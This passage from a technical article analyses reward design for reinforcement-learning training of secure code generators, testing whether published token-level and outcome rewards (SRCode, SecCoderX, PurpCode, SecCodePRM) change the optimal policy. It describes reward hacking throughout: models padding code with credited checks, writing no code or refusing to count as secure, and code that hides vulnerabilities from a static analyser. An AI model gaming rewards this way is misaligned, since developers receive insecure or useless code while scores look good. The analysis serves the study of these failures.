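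average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With the added reward included, the optimal policy is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((R(x, y) + G(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for R + G and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise.

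This optimum differs in kind from the earlier one. There is exactly one optimal policy, and it gives some probability to every program that the reference model could write. An added reward can therefore do damage without putting a bad program in first place. For two programs y and z, it multiplies the odds of y against z by

exp((G(x, y) − G(x, z)) / β)

If G is constant, this factor is 1 for every pair and the optimal policy does not change. If any two programs have different totals, their odds change, and so does the optimal policy. So with a KL penalty, the total must be constant to preserve the optimal policy, even for a single known base objective.

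The factor can be large. A difference of 0.5 in the added total, such as the one between C and A, multiplies the odds by about 1.6 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

The margin condition does not help either. Suppose the base objective gives A a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, β is 0.1, and the reference model writes C a thousand times as often as A. Without the bonus, the base reward multiplies the odds of A against C by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy writes A about 22 times as often as C. The bonus gives C 0.5 more than A, which cuts this factor to e⁵, or about 148, so the optimal policy now writes C about seven times as often as A. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy would still choose A, because C's advantage from the bonus is smaller than the base gap of 1.

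As β shrinks, the optimal policy concentrates on the programs with the highest R + G, and the margin condition matters again. But for any fixed β, the margin only limits how far the odds can shift.

The KL penalty also fails the test. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *TreeBoN*, by rewriting the objective, that the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, plus a reward of β log π_ref for each token. Rafailov and colleagues describe training that gives this reward token by token. The token rewards add up to β log π_ref(y | x), which is higher for programs to which the reference model assigns higher probability. Trainers accept this change to the optimum because they want the model to stay close to the reference. The base objective in such training therefore includes the penalty, and the question is whether a security reward changes the optimum of that penalised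 objective.

### How this fits with the known classification

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave various things that depend on it unchanged in a fixed environment. They wanted to know how much of a reward function researchers can recover from data, such as demonstrations or human comparisons. If two rewards lead to identical data, researchers can't tell them apart, however much of that data they collect.

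Their definition of potential shaping already includes a potential of zero at terminal states. They assume a finite number of states and a discount below 1, so their theorems don't literally cover undiscounted text, but the conditions have the same form. In terms of added totals for a given prompt, they become:

| What must stay the same | Condition on the added total G |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every program | Zero for every program |
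| The optimal policies under every base objective | The same for every program |
| The optimal policy under one base objective with a KL penalty | The same for every program |
| The optimal policies under one base objective, without a penalty | R + G is highest for exactly the programs with the highest R |

The third row corresponds to their theorem on policies trained with an entropy bonus. Only two kinds of change to the reward leave such a policy the same. One is potential shaping, and the other is what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. In text generation each token has only one outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute, and only potential shaping is left.

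The last row allows much more. Skalse and colleagues call these changes *optimality-preserving transformations*, and show that the new reward can assign completely different values to states as long as the best actions in each state stay the same. (Their condition also covers states that an optimal policy never reaches. The one in the table covers only the programs that an optimal policy might write, and so is slightly looser.)

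Their work also shows why a model cannot learn from whole-program comparisons which tokens deserve credit. If people compare only finished programs for the same prompt, their choices depend on differences between total returns. Any two token-level rewards whose totals differ by a constant then fit the data equally well, even if one gives credit for the bounds check and the other for the closing brace.

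Doubling the base reward is a simple case where the last two rows of the table differ. It adds a reward with G = R, which fails the constant-total test whenever two programs have different base returns. Without a KL penalty, the best programs are still the best. With the penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so the optimal policy moves further from the reference model.

A security reward could also leave the optimal policy unchanged if its total were always highest for the programs that the base objective already ranks first. But that depends on how accurate the detector is and on what the base objective counts as best, whereas a constant total leaves the optimal policy unchanged regardless of either.

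## Which objective should the security signal leave unchanged?

Whether a security reward preserves the optimal policy depends on what we count as the base objective. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing the ordinary tests and another 1 if a detector finds nothing wrong with it. Training is the same whether we define the base objective as the tests alone or as the tests plus the detector's result. If it is the tests alone, the detector's point is an added reward, and it fails the constant-total test because some programs earn it and others don't. If it is both, there is no added reward to check.

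Trainers could plausibly choose any of three base objectives: functional tests alone, tests plus a detector's final verdict, or tests plus actual security, which they can approximate by attacking the program. The table shows how the four programs from the first section score under each objective. A is correct and safe, B lacks the lower bound, C adds redundant checks to B, and D always returns −1. Where an objective has two parts, each is worth half a point. The detector has two rows to show two kinds of mistake. One version overlooks the missing bound, and the other flags any function that reads an array without a null check.

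| Base objective | A | B | C | D | Optimal programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Any mixture of A, B and C |
| Tests and a detector that overlooks the missing bound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Any mixture of A, B and C |
| Tests and a detector that insists on null checks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | C |
| Tests and attacks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

A token-level reward with a constant total leaves the last column as it is, whichever row the trainers pick.

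### Functional tests alone

If the base objective rewards only passing the tests, A and B earn the same reward. A signal that passes the constant-total test leaves them tied, so it cannot make the optimum more secure. Adding a KL penalty does not help, because the optimal policy then produces tied programs in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model writes B four times as often as A, the optimal policy does too.

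Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained models on unit tests alone, on a static analyser alone, and on both. On their main set of security tasks, training on tests alone raised the share of working programs from a seven-billion-parameter model from 30% to 78%. The share of those working programs that passed the analyser was 37% both before and after. (In two smaller models it fell.)

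Training can also resolve a tie in favour of unsafe code. On a second set of tasks, about database queries, the same training raised the share of working programs from 65% to 87%, but the share of working programs that passed the analyser fell from 91% to 4%. Safe and unsafe queries earned the same reward, so the objective gave the model no incentive to keep writing safe ones.

### Tests plus the detector's verdict

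If the base objective includes the detector's verdict, a signal that passes the test preserves an optimum that reflects the detector's errors. When the detector misses a flaw, insecure programs score the same as secure ones. This error is likely for B because static analysers, as Rahman and colleagues note, often miss a flaw that consists of a missing check. A false alarm can do more damage. With the detector that requires null checks, C is the only optimal program, and a dense signal that preserves this optimum would help the model learn C.

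Including an imperfect verdict can still be much better than leaving it out. On Yao and colleagues' main tasks, 29% of the seven-billion-parameter model's programs passed both the tests and the analyser after training on tests alone, 29% after training on the analyser alone, and 62% after training on both. These figures overstate the benefit of the combined reward, since the analyser used in training was also used for grading. But Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained a model of the same size with this reward, and it still scored 57% on unit and safety tests that the reward had not used.

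### Tests plus attacks

A developer wants the third objective, under which only A is optimal. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent with a version of it. A patch earns 1 if it passes both functional and security tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional ones, and −0.5 if it fails both. A patch that works and is secure therefore earns 0.5 more than one that only works, and any added reward would have to stay within that margin. The full recipe raised the share of tasks solved securely by up to 6.9 points on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, but it also includes supervised training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward.

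Le and colleagues compared the second and third objectives directly. Half of their reward was always the unit-test pass rate. The other half came from Yao and colleagues' static analyser, the process reward model SecCodePRM, attacks, or an average of two of these. For the attacks, a language model wrote scripts that ran the program on hostile input, and fixed rules checked what happened. The table gives the share of programs that passed unit and safety tests not used in training.

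| Security half of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six models steadily increased their own training reward. With the analyser or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's score on the unused tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising, as we would expect if the two objectives have different optima.

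Attacks also only approximate security. To save time, Le and colleagues generated the attack scripts once and reused them throughout training, and warn that the model may specialise to them. A program loses the security half only if a script triggers a recorded violation. If no script tests a negative number, B gets full marks and ties with A. Le and colleagues accepted such misses to avoid false alarms, which would repeatedly penalise correct code and push the model towards over-defensive programs that work less well. The two combinations with attacks did better than attacks alone, probably because the detectors catch some flaws that the scripts miss.

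In Yao and colleagues' own comparison, the analyser worked better as the security reward. When they replaced it with safety unit tests, the larger model's combined score was 32% instead of 62%. Grading by the analyser favours the model trained on it, but that doesn't explain why the model trained on safety tests also passed fewer functional tests, 63% against 76%. The more accurate objective may have been harder to learn from. It is also often unavailable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that reliable signals from running the code are often missing or weak for detecting and repairing vulnerabilities, so many trainers will have to settle for the second objective.

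### Changing the optimum in the outcome reward

Under functional tests alone, B is optimal. Any reward that removes B from the optimum has to give A more than B, so it fails the constant-total test relative to the functional tests. Security training therefore has to change the optimum, and the best place to do that is the outcome reward. There, the weight on the security score caps how much that score can change a program's total, and anyone can calculate from the formula which programs score highest. With bonuses for individual tokens, the weight given to security depends on how many tokens the detector marks. Once the outcome reward reflects what the trainers want, they can add, replace or remove a dense signal with a constant total without changing which programs are optimal.

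*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) uses an almost all-or-nothing outcome reward. A response gets 1 if it passes every check that applies to its prompt and 0 if it fails any. The safety checks are Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru and a language-model judge that flags responses that assist cyberattacks. The utility checks are functional tests and a second judge that flags unnecessary refusals. Early in training, models learned to write no code, because a response without code always counts as secure. On secure-coding tasks, *PurpCode* therefore gives the full reward only to responses that contain code, and gives refusals 0.8.

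Secure code still earns more than a refusal, so the optimal policy is to write it. But a model whose code might fail can earn more by refusing. If its code has a 70% chance of passing, writing it earns 0.7 on average, while refusing earns 0.8. The trained models did not refuse too much, perhaps because the training also penalised unnecessary refusals. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 98% of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 90%.

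Code does not have to work to earn full reward on a secure-coding task, so a Python version of Program D would earn it. The model has to learn to write useful programs from other prompts in the mixture, which come with functional tests. The results fit this. Liu and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs rose from 40% to 98% on CodeLMSec, which a static analyser scores. On the Python part of CWEval, which also requires the code to work, the share rose from 48% to 52%, which may be a difference of one task.

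Sijwali's SecureCodeRL uses a weighted sum of a program's functional score (0.6) and its security score from Bandit (0.4) as the reward. The functional score is 0.2 for a program that parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 as it passes more tests. A program that prints the wrong answer but raises no Bandit warnings therefore earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A program that passes every test earns less if its security score is below 0.4, so when a task requires something Bandit flags, the optimum can be a program that raises no warnings but doesn't work.

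Sijwali's evaluation used 20 prompts per model, and Bandit found nothing to penalise in any of the programs. Every program therefore received the same 0.4 for security, so the results cannot show whether the security term helps.

### SecCoderX's reward, term by term

SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, has no functional tests in its reward. Writing tests for its 24,000 training prompts would have cost too much, and the available judging models were either expensive or unreliable. The reward instead compares each program with a reference, the answer the model gave to the same prompt before training:

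r = r_format + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| r_format | 1 if the answer marks its code as a code block, otherwise 0 |
| r_vul | 2 if the trained detector finds no vulnerability, otherwise 0 |
| r_len | 1 if the line count is between 30% below and 50% above the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% below, otherwise −2 |
| r_ast | Similarity between the two programs' syntax trees, ignoring names, from 0 to 1 |

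The paper justifies the length term on the grounds that empty code would always count as safe. The interaction term, the last part of the formula, makes a clean verdict valuable only when the code is a reasonable length. An empty code block scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, while an insecure program of normal length scores 2.

Suppose the reference is Program B. C is then 57% longer than the reference and D is 57% shorter.

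| Program | Detector catches the missing bound | Detector overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Between 6 and 8 | Between 6 and 8 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | −1 | Between −7 and −3 |
| D | Between −7 and −3 | Between −7 and −3 |

If the detector catches the flaw, A scores much higher than B. If it doesn't, B gets 8 because its syntax tree matches the reference perfectly, and A gets slightly less because of its extra condition. The similarity term then breaks what would have been a tie in favor of the original insecure program.

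The length limits also mean that a genuine fix needing 60% more lines earns −3 or less, so the model gets more reward by leaving the flaw in. And because no term checks whether the program works, a version of D padded to the normal length would earn at least 6.

SecCoderX nevertheless improved on the original models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two benchmarks, it raised the share of safe programs from 47.6% to 54.0% but lowered the functionality score from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which counts a program's functionality only if the program is safe, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, reduced the combined score to about 20%. On CWEval alone, which uses tests to measure functionality, SecCoderX raised the combined score less, from 32.9% to 34.3%, and for CodeLlama-7B the score fell by 0.9 points.

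An ablation on the same Qwen model shows the effect of removing each term, in percentage points:

| Term removed | Safety | Functionality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Syntax-tree similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

Without the similarity term, the model found more security fixes but broke more programs, and the combined score rose slightly. The case for keeping the term therefore depends on how much a developer values working code over safe code. Trainers could disagree about that, but with an explicit formula they can at least see the choice and measure its effects.

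### Wanting a different optimum

Someone who rewards defensive tokens could reply that they intend to change the optimum. This is a fair defence, because security training has to change it somewhere.

Developers also have good reasons to want more defensive code than any attack test can justify. The task specifies a non-null array, so no valid test will fail because A lacks a null check. But callers sometimes pass null anyway, and a careful developer might well prefer a version of A with the check.

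A designer who changes the optimum on purpose still has to rank the programs correctly, which here means A with a null check first, then A, then C. If the outcome reward includes an extra 0.1 for a null check only when the program passes both the tests and the attacks, the three programs receive 1.1, 1 and 0.5, in that order.

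## Do the token-level rewards published for secure code pass the test?

SRCode, Quan and colleagues' method for training code models with token-level security rewards, fails the constant-total test. A program's added reward grows with the number of tokens that the judging model credits, so a longer program with more defensive code can receive more reward than a shorter, equally secure one. On the more likely reading of the paper, a vulnerability lowers a program's reward by no more than a single credited token raises it. The trained models still wrote more secure code than models trained without the token rewards.

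### What SRCode adds to a program's reward

SRCode first fine-tunes a model on tasks built from vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repairs. It then applies reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. During this stage, the judging model lists the tokens that deserve credit, checks each program for vulnerabilities and missing header files, and sets a penalty based on how serious the problems are.

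Each listed token earns α, which Quan and colleagues set to 0.2. If the judge finds a vulnerability, the penalty is spread evenly over all the program's tokens. Without discounting, the added total is therefore

G(x, y) = 0.2 × n(y) − P(y)

where n(y) is the number of credited tokens in program y and P(y) is its whole penalty, or zero if the judge finds nothing wrong. Two secure programs with different numbers of credited tokens already have different totals, so the reward fails.

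Quan and colleagues don't give the discount factor. They say that the base reward comes from a fine-tuned reward model, but not what it measures. In one passage they blame the weak results of ordinary PPO on the lack of an explicit security objective, but in another they say that it learns from security rewards for whole programs.

It is also unclear how the training code matches the judge's list to the program, because the list contains strings without positions. If the code matches by string, listing `NULL` once gives credit to every `NULL` in the program, and Program C has three. Matching by position would require another step to determine which `NULL` the list refers to.

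The most important missing detail is what the penalty limit applies to. Quan and colleagues set the "upper bound of negative rewards" to 0.2, which could limit the penalty for the whole program or for each token. The judge is prompted to give one number per program, which suggests the limit applies to the whole program. None of these details could make the total constant, but they do affect which program gets the highest reward.

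### Scores for the four programs

Suppose the 0.2 limit applies to the whole program and the base reward is 1 for Program A and 0 for the other three. Suppose also that the judge credits 6 tokens in A, 3 in B, 20 in C and 2 in D, and that it detects the missing lower bound in B and C and gives both the full penalty. These numbers are made up, but they are consistent with the judge's instructions, which are to mark defensive checks, with no requirement that the checks be needed.

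| Program | Base reward | Credit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and safe | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| B: lacks the lower bound | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C: B with redundant checks | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| D: always returns −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A padded to 20 credited tokens | 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

C now beats A by 1.6, even though the judge caught C's flaw. Any program whose flaw the judge catches can also beat A if it has at least seven more credited tokens than A, since six offset the lost base reward and the penalty.

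C is still not optimal, because a padded version of A scores 5.0. The first effect of the added reward is therefore bloat, since the best program is now A plus as many checks as the judge will credit.

The penalty is also much weaker than Quan and colleagues intend. They want it to make the entire vulnerable program less likely. But C has about 110 tokens, so each one loses less than 0.002, while each credited token gains 0.2. Two credited tokens are enough to give a vulnerable program a higher total added reward than a harmless program with none.

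Limiting program length would partly contain this problem. SecCoderX's reward includes a length term that limits growth but allows a moderate amount, because security fixes usually add code. SRCode's reward has no such term. Adding one would reduce the largest possible difference in total added reward between programs, but the total would still vary among programs of permitted length.

### When insecure code becomes optimal

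As with the bonus for `if` statements, working code competes with padding once a program reaches the maximum length.

With the base reward above, a useless program full of checks scores higher than a padded A if leaving out the working code makes room for more than five extra credited tokens. An insecure program needs more than six, because it also incurs the penalty. A length limit is therefore more likely to make useless code optimal than to make insecure code optimal.

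The result changes if the base reward comes from ordinary tests, which B and C pass. Insecure code then loses only the 0.2 penalty, so it scores higher if leaving out the safe implementation makes room for two more credited tokens. Suppose parsing the input safely takes thirty tokens, few of which earn credit, while an unsafe library call takes five. The unsafe version can use the other twenty-five tokens for null checks, which earn credit.

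The token-level reward doesn't penalize a flaw that the judge misses. If the base reward doesn't penalize it either, C and the padded version of A both score 5.0, and an optimal policy can write either. A judge that focuses on the defensive tokens in C may well conclude that the program is carefully written.

Insecure code can also score higher than secure code if it offers more opportunities for reward. Copying a string by hand requires a null check, a length check and a terminator, whereas a program that never copies the string needs none of them. If the copying program gets its length check slightly wrong, it loses 0.2 but may gain several times that from its other precautions. A stricter judge that gave no reward for redundant checks would prevent the bloat but make this problem worse, because the simpler program could no longer make up the difference by adding them.

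*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, warns that reinforcement learning for avoiding vulnerabilities "can reward any artifact that avoids a checker". It recommends connecting rewards to how an attack works. The training signal would identify how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation, then credit the smallest edit that blocks it without breaking the functional tests. For Program B, that edit is `i < 0`, so C's repeated checks would earn nothing. This reward would also fail the constant-total test relative to functional tests, but by moving the optimum from B to A.

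### If every token pays the penalty

Now suppose each token of a vulnerable program loses 0.2. If every keyword, name, number, operator and punctuation mark counts as one token, A has 64 tokens, B 60, C 110 and D 22. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Program | Whole-program penalty | Per-token penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.4 | −11.4 |
| C | 3.8 | −18.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |
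| A padded to 20 credited tokens | 5.0 | 5.0 |

This removes the incentive to write C. In a vulnerable program, a credited token gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, for a net of zero, and every other token loses 0.2, so extra checks can't offset the penalty for a flaw that the judge has caught. Extra checks still raise the reward in secure programs, so padded A still scores higher than A and the reward still fails the test.

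The larger penalty creates a different problem, because a model that can't write secure code reliably does better by not trying. Suppose a model's attempts at the task produce A 80% of the time and B otherwise. Its average reward is

0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × (−11.4) = −0.52

while always writing D earns 0.4. The model has to succeed about 87% of the time before trying is worthwhile. With the whole-program penalty, the same model averages 1.84 and should keep trying.

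False alarms also matter more under the per-token reading. If the judge wrongly flags A, A's reward falls to −10.6, well below D's, whereas with the whole-program penalty it would fall only to 2.0. The per-token reading therefore protects strongly against flaws the judge can detect, but it makes the optimum depend heavily on the judge not raising false alarms.

### What happened in SRCode's experiments

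Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with and without each stage of their method. The CWEval column gives the share of C and C++ tasks on which the program worked and passed the attack tests. The CodeLMSec score is the share of valid programs in which CodeQL found no vulnerability. The CyberSecEval score is the share of tasks on which the benchmark's own security check found no vulnerability.

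| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Token rewards | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Yes | No | No | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| No | Yes | No | 26.9% | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The token rewards improved every score, whether or not fine-tuning came first. The CWEval result is the most persuasive, because those tests run the program, so a model can't pass them by writing code that only looks defensive. But the gain of 7.7 points is small, probably four tasks out of 52, since all the C and C++ scores are multiples of 1/52. The gain was the same size without fine-tuning, which makes luck less likely.

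Training didn't reduce general coding ability either. On HumanEval Pro, where a model must solve a problem and then reuse its solution in a harder one, the seven-billion-parameter model improved from 65.9% to 69.5%. On MBPP Pro, a similar benchmark, it stayed at 64.8%. Two other small models improved slightly or stayed the same.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the improvement came from rewarding individual tokens. Reinforcement learning without the token rewards made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three security benchmarks, so the base reward was apparently a poor guide to security. Adding the judge's assessment in any form might have improved that reward.

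To find out where SRCode's gain comes from, trainers could add up the same credits and penalties for each program and give the total as a reward at the last token. Without discounting, every program would have the same return as under SRCode, so the optimal policies would be the same. If this control matched SRCode's 38.5%, the gain would come from what the judge rewards. If it stayed near 30.8%, the gain would come from rewarding particular tokens. Quan and colleagues compare SRCode only with training that leaves out the judge's rewards.

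Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, came closer to testing whether it matters where in the code the training signal is applied. A language model marks places in secure code where a programmer could easily have made an unsafe choice, such as just before the name of a string-copying function. In a form of self-play, the model being trained writes its own continuation from each place, and training makes the secure original more likely relative to that continuation. CodeLlama-7B then passed CodeQL's checks on 75.8% of Python prompts, compared with 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The same kind of self-play without the marked places reached 69.6%, so choosing the places seems to have added about six percentage points.

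The constant-total test doesn't apply directly to this method, because no token receives a reward. The loss compares whole programs and averages over the marked points, so a program can't increase its score by containing more of them. But training never checks whether the model's continuation is insecure, so it pushes the model towards the original code even when the model's own version is just as safe. This trains the model to write like the examples, so their quality limits the quality of the training target.

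The method also did poorly on out-of-bounds reads, the flaw in Program B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the unsafe decision and where it causes harm. In B, the comparison with `len` looks reasonable, and the out-of-bounds read happens only when `return arr[i]` runs.

### The case study

Quan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of token rewards with the CWEval task on which Programs A to D are based. When the index is invalid, the code from the model trained without token rewards prints an error message and calls `exit`, which ends the whole process. The SRCode model's code returns −1, as the task requires. They conclude that token rewards taught the model to make precise local repairs, while ordinary PPO taught it a generic way of handling errors.

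The printed code doesn't show that token rewards taught the model to prevent out-of-bounds reads. Both versions reject trailing text, negative indexes and indexes that are too large, using nearly the same condition. If the judge credits defensive checks, both should receive about the same credit for them. The versions differ in what happens after the check, and an ordinary functional test would catch that difference by passing an invalid index and looking for −1. The difference does matter for security, because calling `exit` could let an attacker crash a service.

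The SRCode version is also short, with no sign of the padding that its reward favours. That isn't surprising after so little training. Training and evaluation together took about 60 GPU-hours, and training updated only small add-on matrices instead of the full models. Quan and colleagues also point out that PPO's limit on each update can cut off part of a large token reward, which slows the model's progress towards the optimum but doesn't change where the optimum is. Plotting the length of programs and the number of credited tokens in them over a longer training run would test directly for bloat, but the published results include neither.

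### A framework that rewards every token

A paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning extends token-level rewards beyond security. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, give each token a weighted sum of several scores. For general Python programming, the weights are:

| Score | Weight |
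|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.7 |
| Valid syntax | 0.1 |
| Ruff, a static analyser that checks style, common errors and some vulnerabilities | 0.1 |
| Similarity of the program's data flow to a reference | 0.1 |

When Ruff reports a problem, the framework finds the tokens responsible and changes their reward. A failed unit test can't be traced to particular tokens, so the framework spreads the test's result uniformly over all the code. It also applies a KL penalty.

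If the base objective is the unit tests, the Ruff term fails the constant-total test. Programs have different numbers of violations, and a violation may cover one token or a whole line, so the added total varies between programs. If the base objective is instead the weighted sum of all the program-level scores, the test is whether spreading those scores over tokens changes the total.

That depends on what "distributed uniformly" means. If the framework divides the 0.7 for passing the tests among the tokens, the total is still 0.7 at any length, and the optimal policy doesn't change. If every token receives the full 0.7, a correct program of 100 tokens receives 70 for passing the tests and a correct program of 150 tokens receives 105. Padding would then raise the reward far more than avoiding vulnerabilities would. If each token responsible for a violation loses 0.1, one extra token in a working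 program offsets the penalties on seven such tokens.

The paper describes this inconsistently. A diagram shows the sum of all the scores being given at every token, but the pseudocode in the appendix combines them into one number per program. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues list normalisation "to reduce length bias in rewards" as future work, which suggests that longer programs did receive larger totals.

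*BoostAPR* shows how to avoid the problem when a reward for the whole program already exists. One model assigns a reward to a bug fix, and a second model divides that reward among the edited sections. The second model converts its scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If the whole-program reward is 0.8 and three edits have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they receive 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The total is 0.8 whatever the weights are, so without discounting, even a badly trained second model can't change the optimal policy, though it can slow down learning by giving credit to the wrong edits.

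Training with the dense-reward framework raised the share of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version with more thorough tests. But the paper doesn't include a security benchmark, so we can't tell whether the Ruff term made programs safer. It also doesn't compare dense rewards with the same scores given only at the end. The paper says that dense rewards significantly speed up learning, but its conclusion says the ablation studies that would show this are still needed.

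These three groups trained only open-weight models with at most seven billion parameters. Larger models trained for longer might gain less from token-level rewards, because they need less help finding the important tokens. They would probably also be better at finding whatever raises the reward, including padding, so the lack of visible bloat in a seven-billion-parameter model's code is only weak evidence that larger models would avoid it.

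### Choosing between programs with SecCodePRM

Yu and colleagues suggest using SecCodePRM as a training reward, but in their code-generation experiments they use its step scores to choose between programs. They have the generator write several candidates, score them with SecCodePRM, and keep those with the highest overall scores, without changing the generator.

The constant-total test is less useful when scores are used to choose between candidates, because a score that was the same for every candidate would pass the test but couldn't distinguish them. The score is the objective in this case, so the highest-scoring programs should also be secure and correct. Whether they are depends partly on how the step scores are combined.

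The abstract describes the method as favouring "higher cumulative reward", which sounds like a sum. The formula is actually a weighted average:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

where rᵢ is the score of step i. The weights sum to 1, and each is proportional to exp(−rᵢ / τ), so steps with low scores count for more. The temperature τ controls how much more. The table compares this formula, with τ = 1, with some simpler ones. Safe steps score 0.9 and vulnerable steps −0.9.

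| Rule | 5 safe steps | 4 safe, 1 vulnerable | 19 safe, 1 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 2.7 | 16.2 |
| Plain average | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Weighted average | 0.9 | −0.18 | 0.47 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If the step scores are summed, adding fifteen harmless steps puts the vulnerable program far ahead of the safe one. The weighted average prevents this, but padding still raises the vulnerable program's score from −0.18 to 0.47, which would beat a secure program whose unusual style earned it 0.4 on every step. A smaller τ brings the weighted average closer to the lowest step score, which padding can't raise.

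The number of steps is also easy to manipulate, because SecCodePRM starts a new step at each blank line. Adding blank lines to a program would change how many scores it receives without changing what it does. Programs A to D have no blank lines, so each is a single step with a single score.

Yu and colleagues tested several ways of combining the scores on SVEN, a security benchmark that CodeQL grades, with ten candidates per task. When choosing one program, the system picked a secure one 62% of the time with a weighted average and 85% of the time with rules based on the lowest score, the last step or a pass-or-fail threshold. The weighted-average formula in this comparison has the opposite sign in the exponent, so it gives more weight to the safest steps. If that isn't a misprint, it may explain the poor result, since a single vulnerable step would have little effect on the score.

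They did guard against another shortcut involving length. In two of the public datasets they considered, vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as secure ones on average. A model trained on them could have learned to treat long code as vulnerable, so they left both datasets out.

SecCodePRM worked well for choosing among 20 candidates on CWEval. The table gives the share of tasks on which the first choice was both correct and secure. The comparison methods either choose the program with the highest probability under the generator or use QwenPRM, a process reward model with no security training.

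| Generator | Highest probability | QwenPRM | SecCodePRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.7% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41.6% | 47.9% | 54.6% |

For the smaller generator, more than half of the gain came from using a process reward model at all, and the rest came from training it on security. SecCodePRM's choices also passed the functional tests more often than either alternative's, so the added security didn't reduce functional correctness.

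Choosing from 20 programs can raise the score only by a limited amount, because the selector can pick only what the generator was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning can change what the generator writes until the score is high. This difference may explain why SecCodePRM did less well as a training reward in Le and colleagues' experiments.

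## How far can satisfying the detector differ from being secure?

Code that satisfies a detector is often insecure. In one comparison with real exploits, about 11% of the code changes that a static analyser passed were exploitable. With standard rules on ordinary generated code, the share is closer to 30%. Neither figure comes from models trained against the analyser, and such training could raise the share.

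### Exploitable code with a clean verdict

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained one group of models to hide vulnerabilities in changes to real web applications and another group to find them. For each change, they built the application, ran its tests and tried an exploit for the relevant type of vulnerability. They also ran a static analyser, but kept its verdict out of the reward so that no model could learn to fool it. On 600 changes, the two methods compared as follows:

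| | An exploit worked | No exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser flagged the change | 390 | 35 |
| Analyser gave a clean verdict | 19 | 156 |

The analyser's verdicts matched the exploit results on 91% of the changes. But a trainer who rewards clean verdicts would reward all 175 changes in the bottom row, of which 19 (10.9%) were exploitable. Pahwa and colleagues worry more about the 35 false alarms, because their attacking models earn rewards for working exploits, and a false alarm would reward an exploit that doesn't work. For someone training a model to write secure code, the 19 missed vulnerabilities are the bigger problem.

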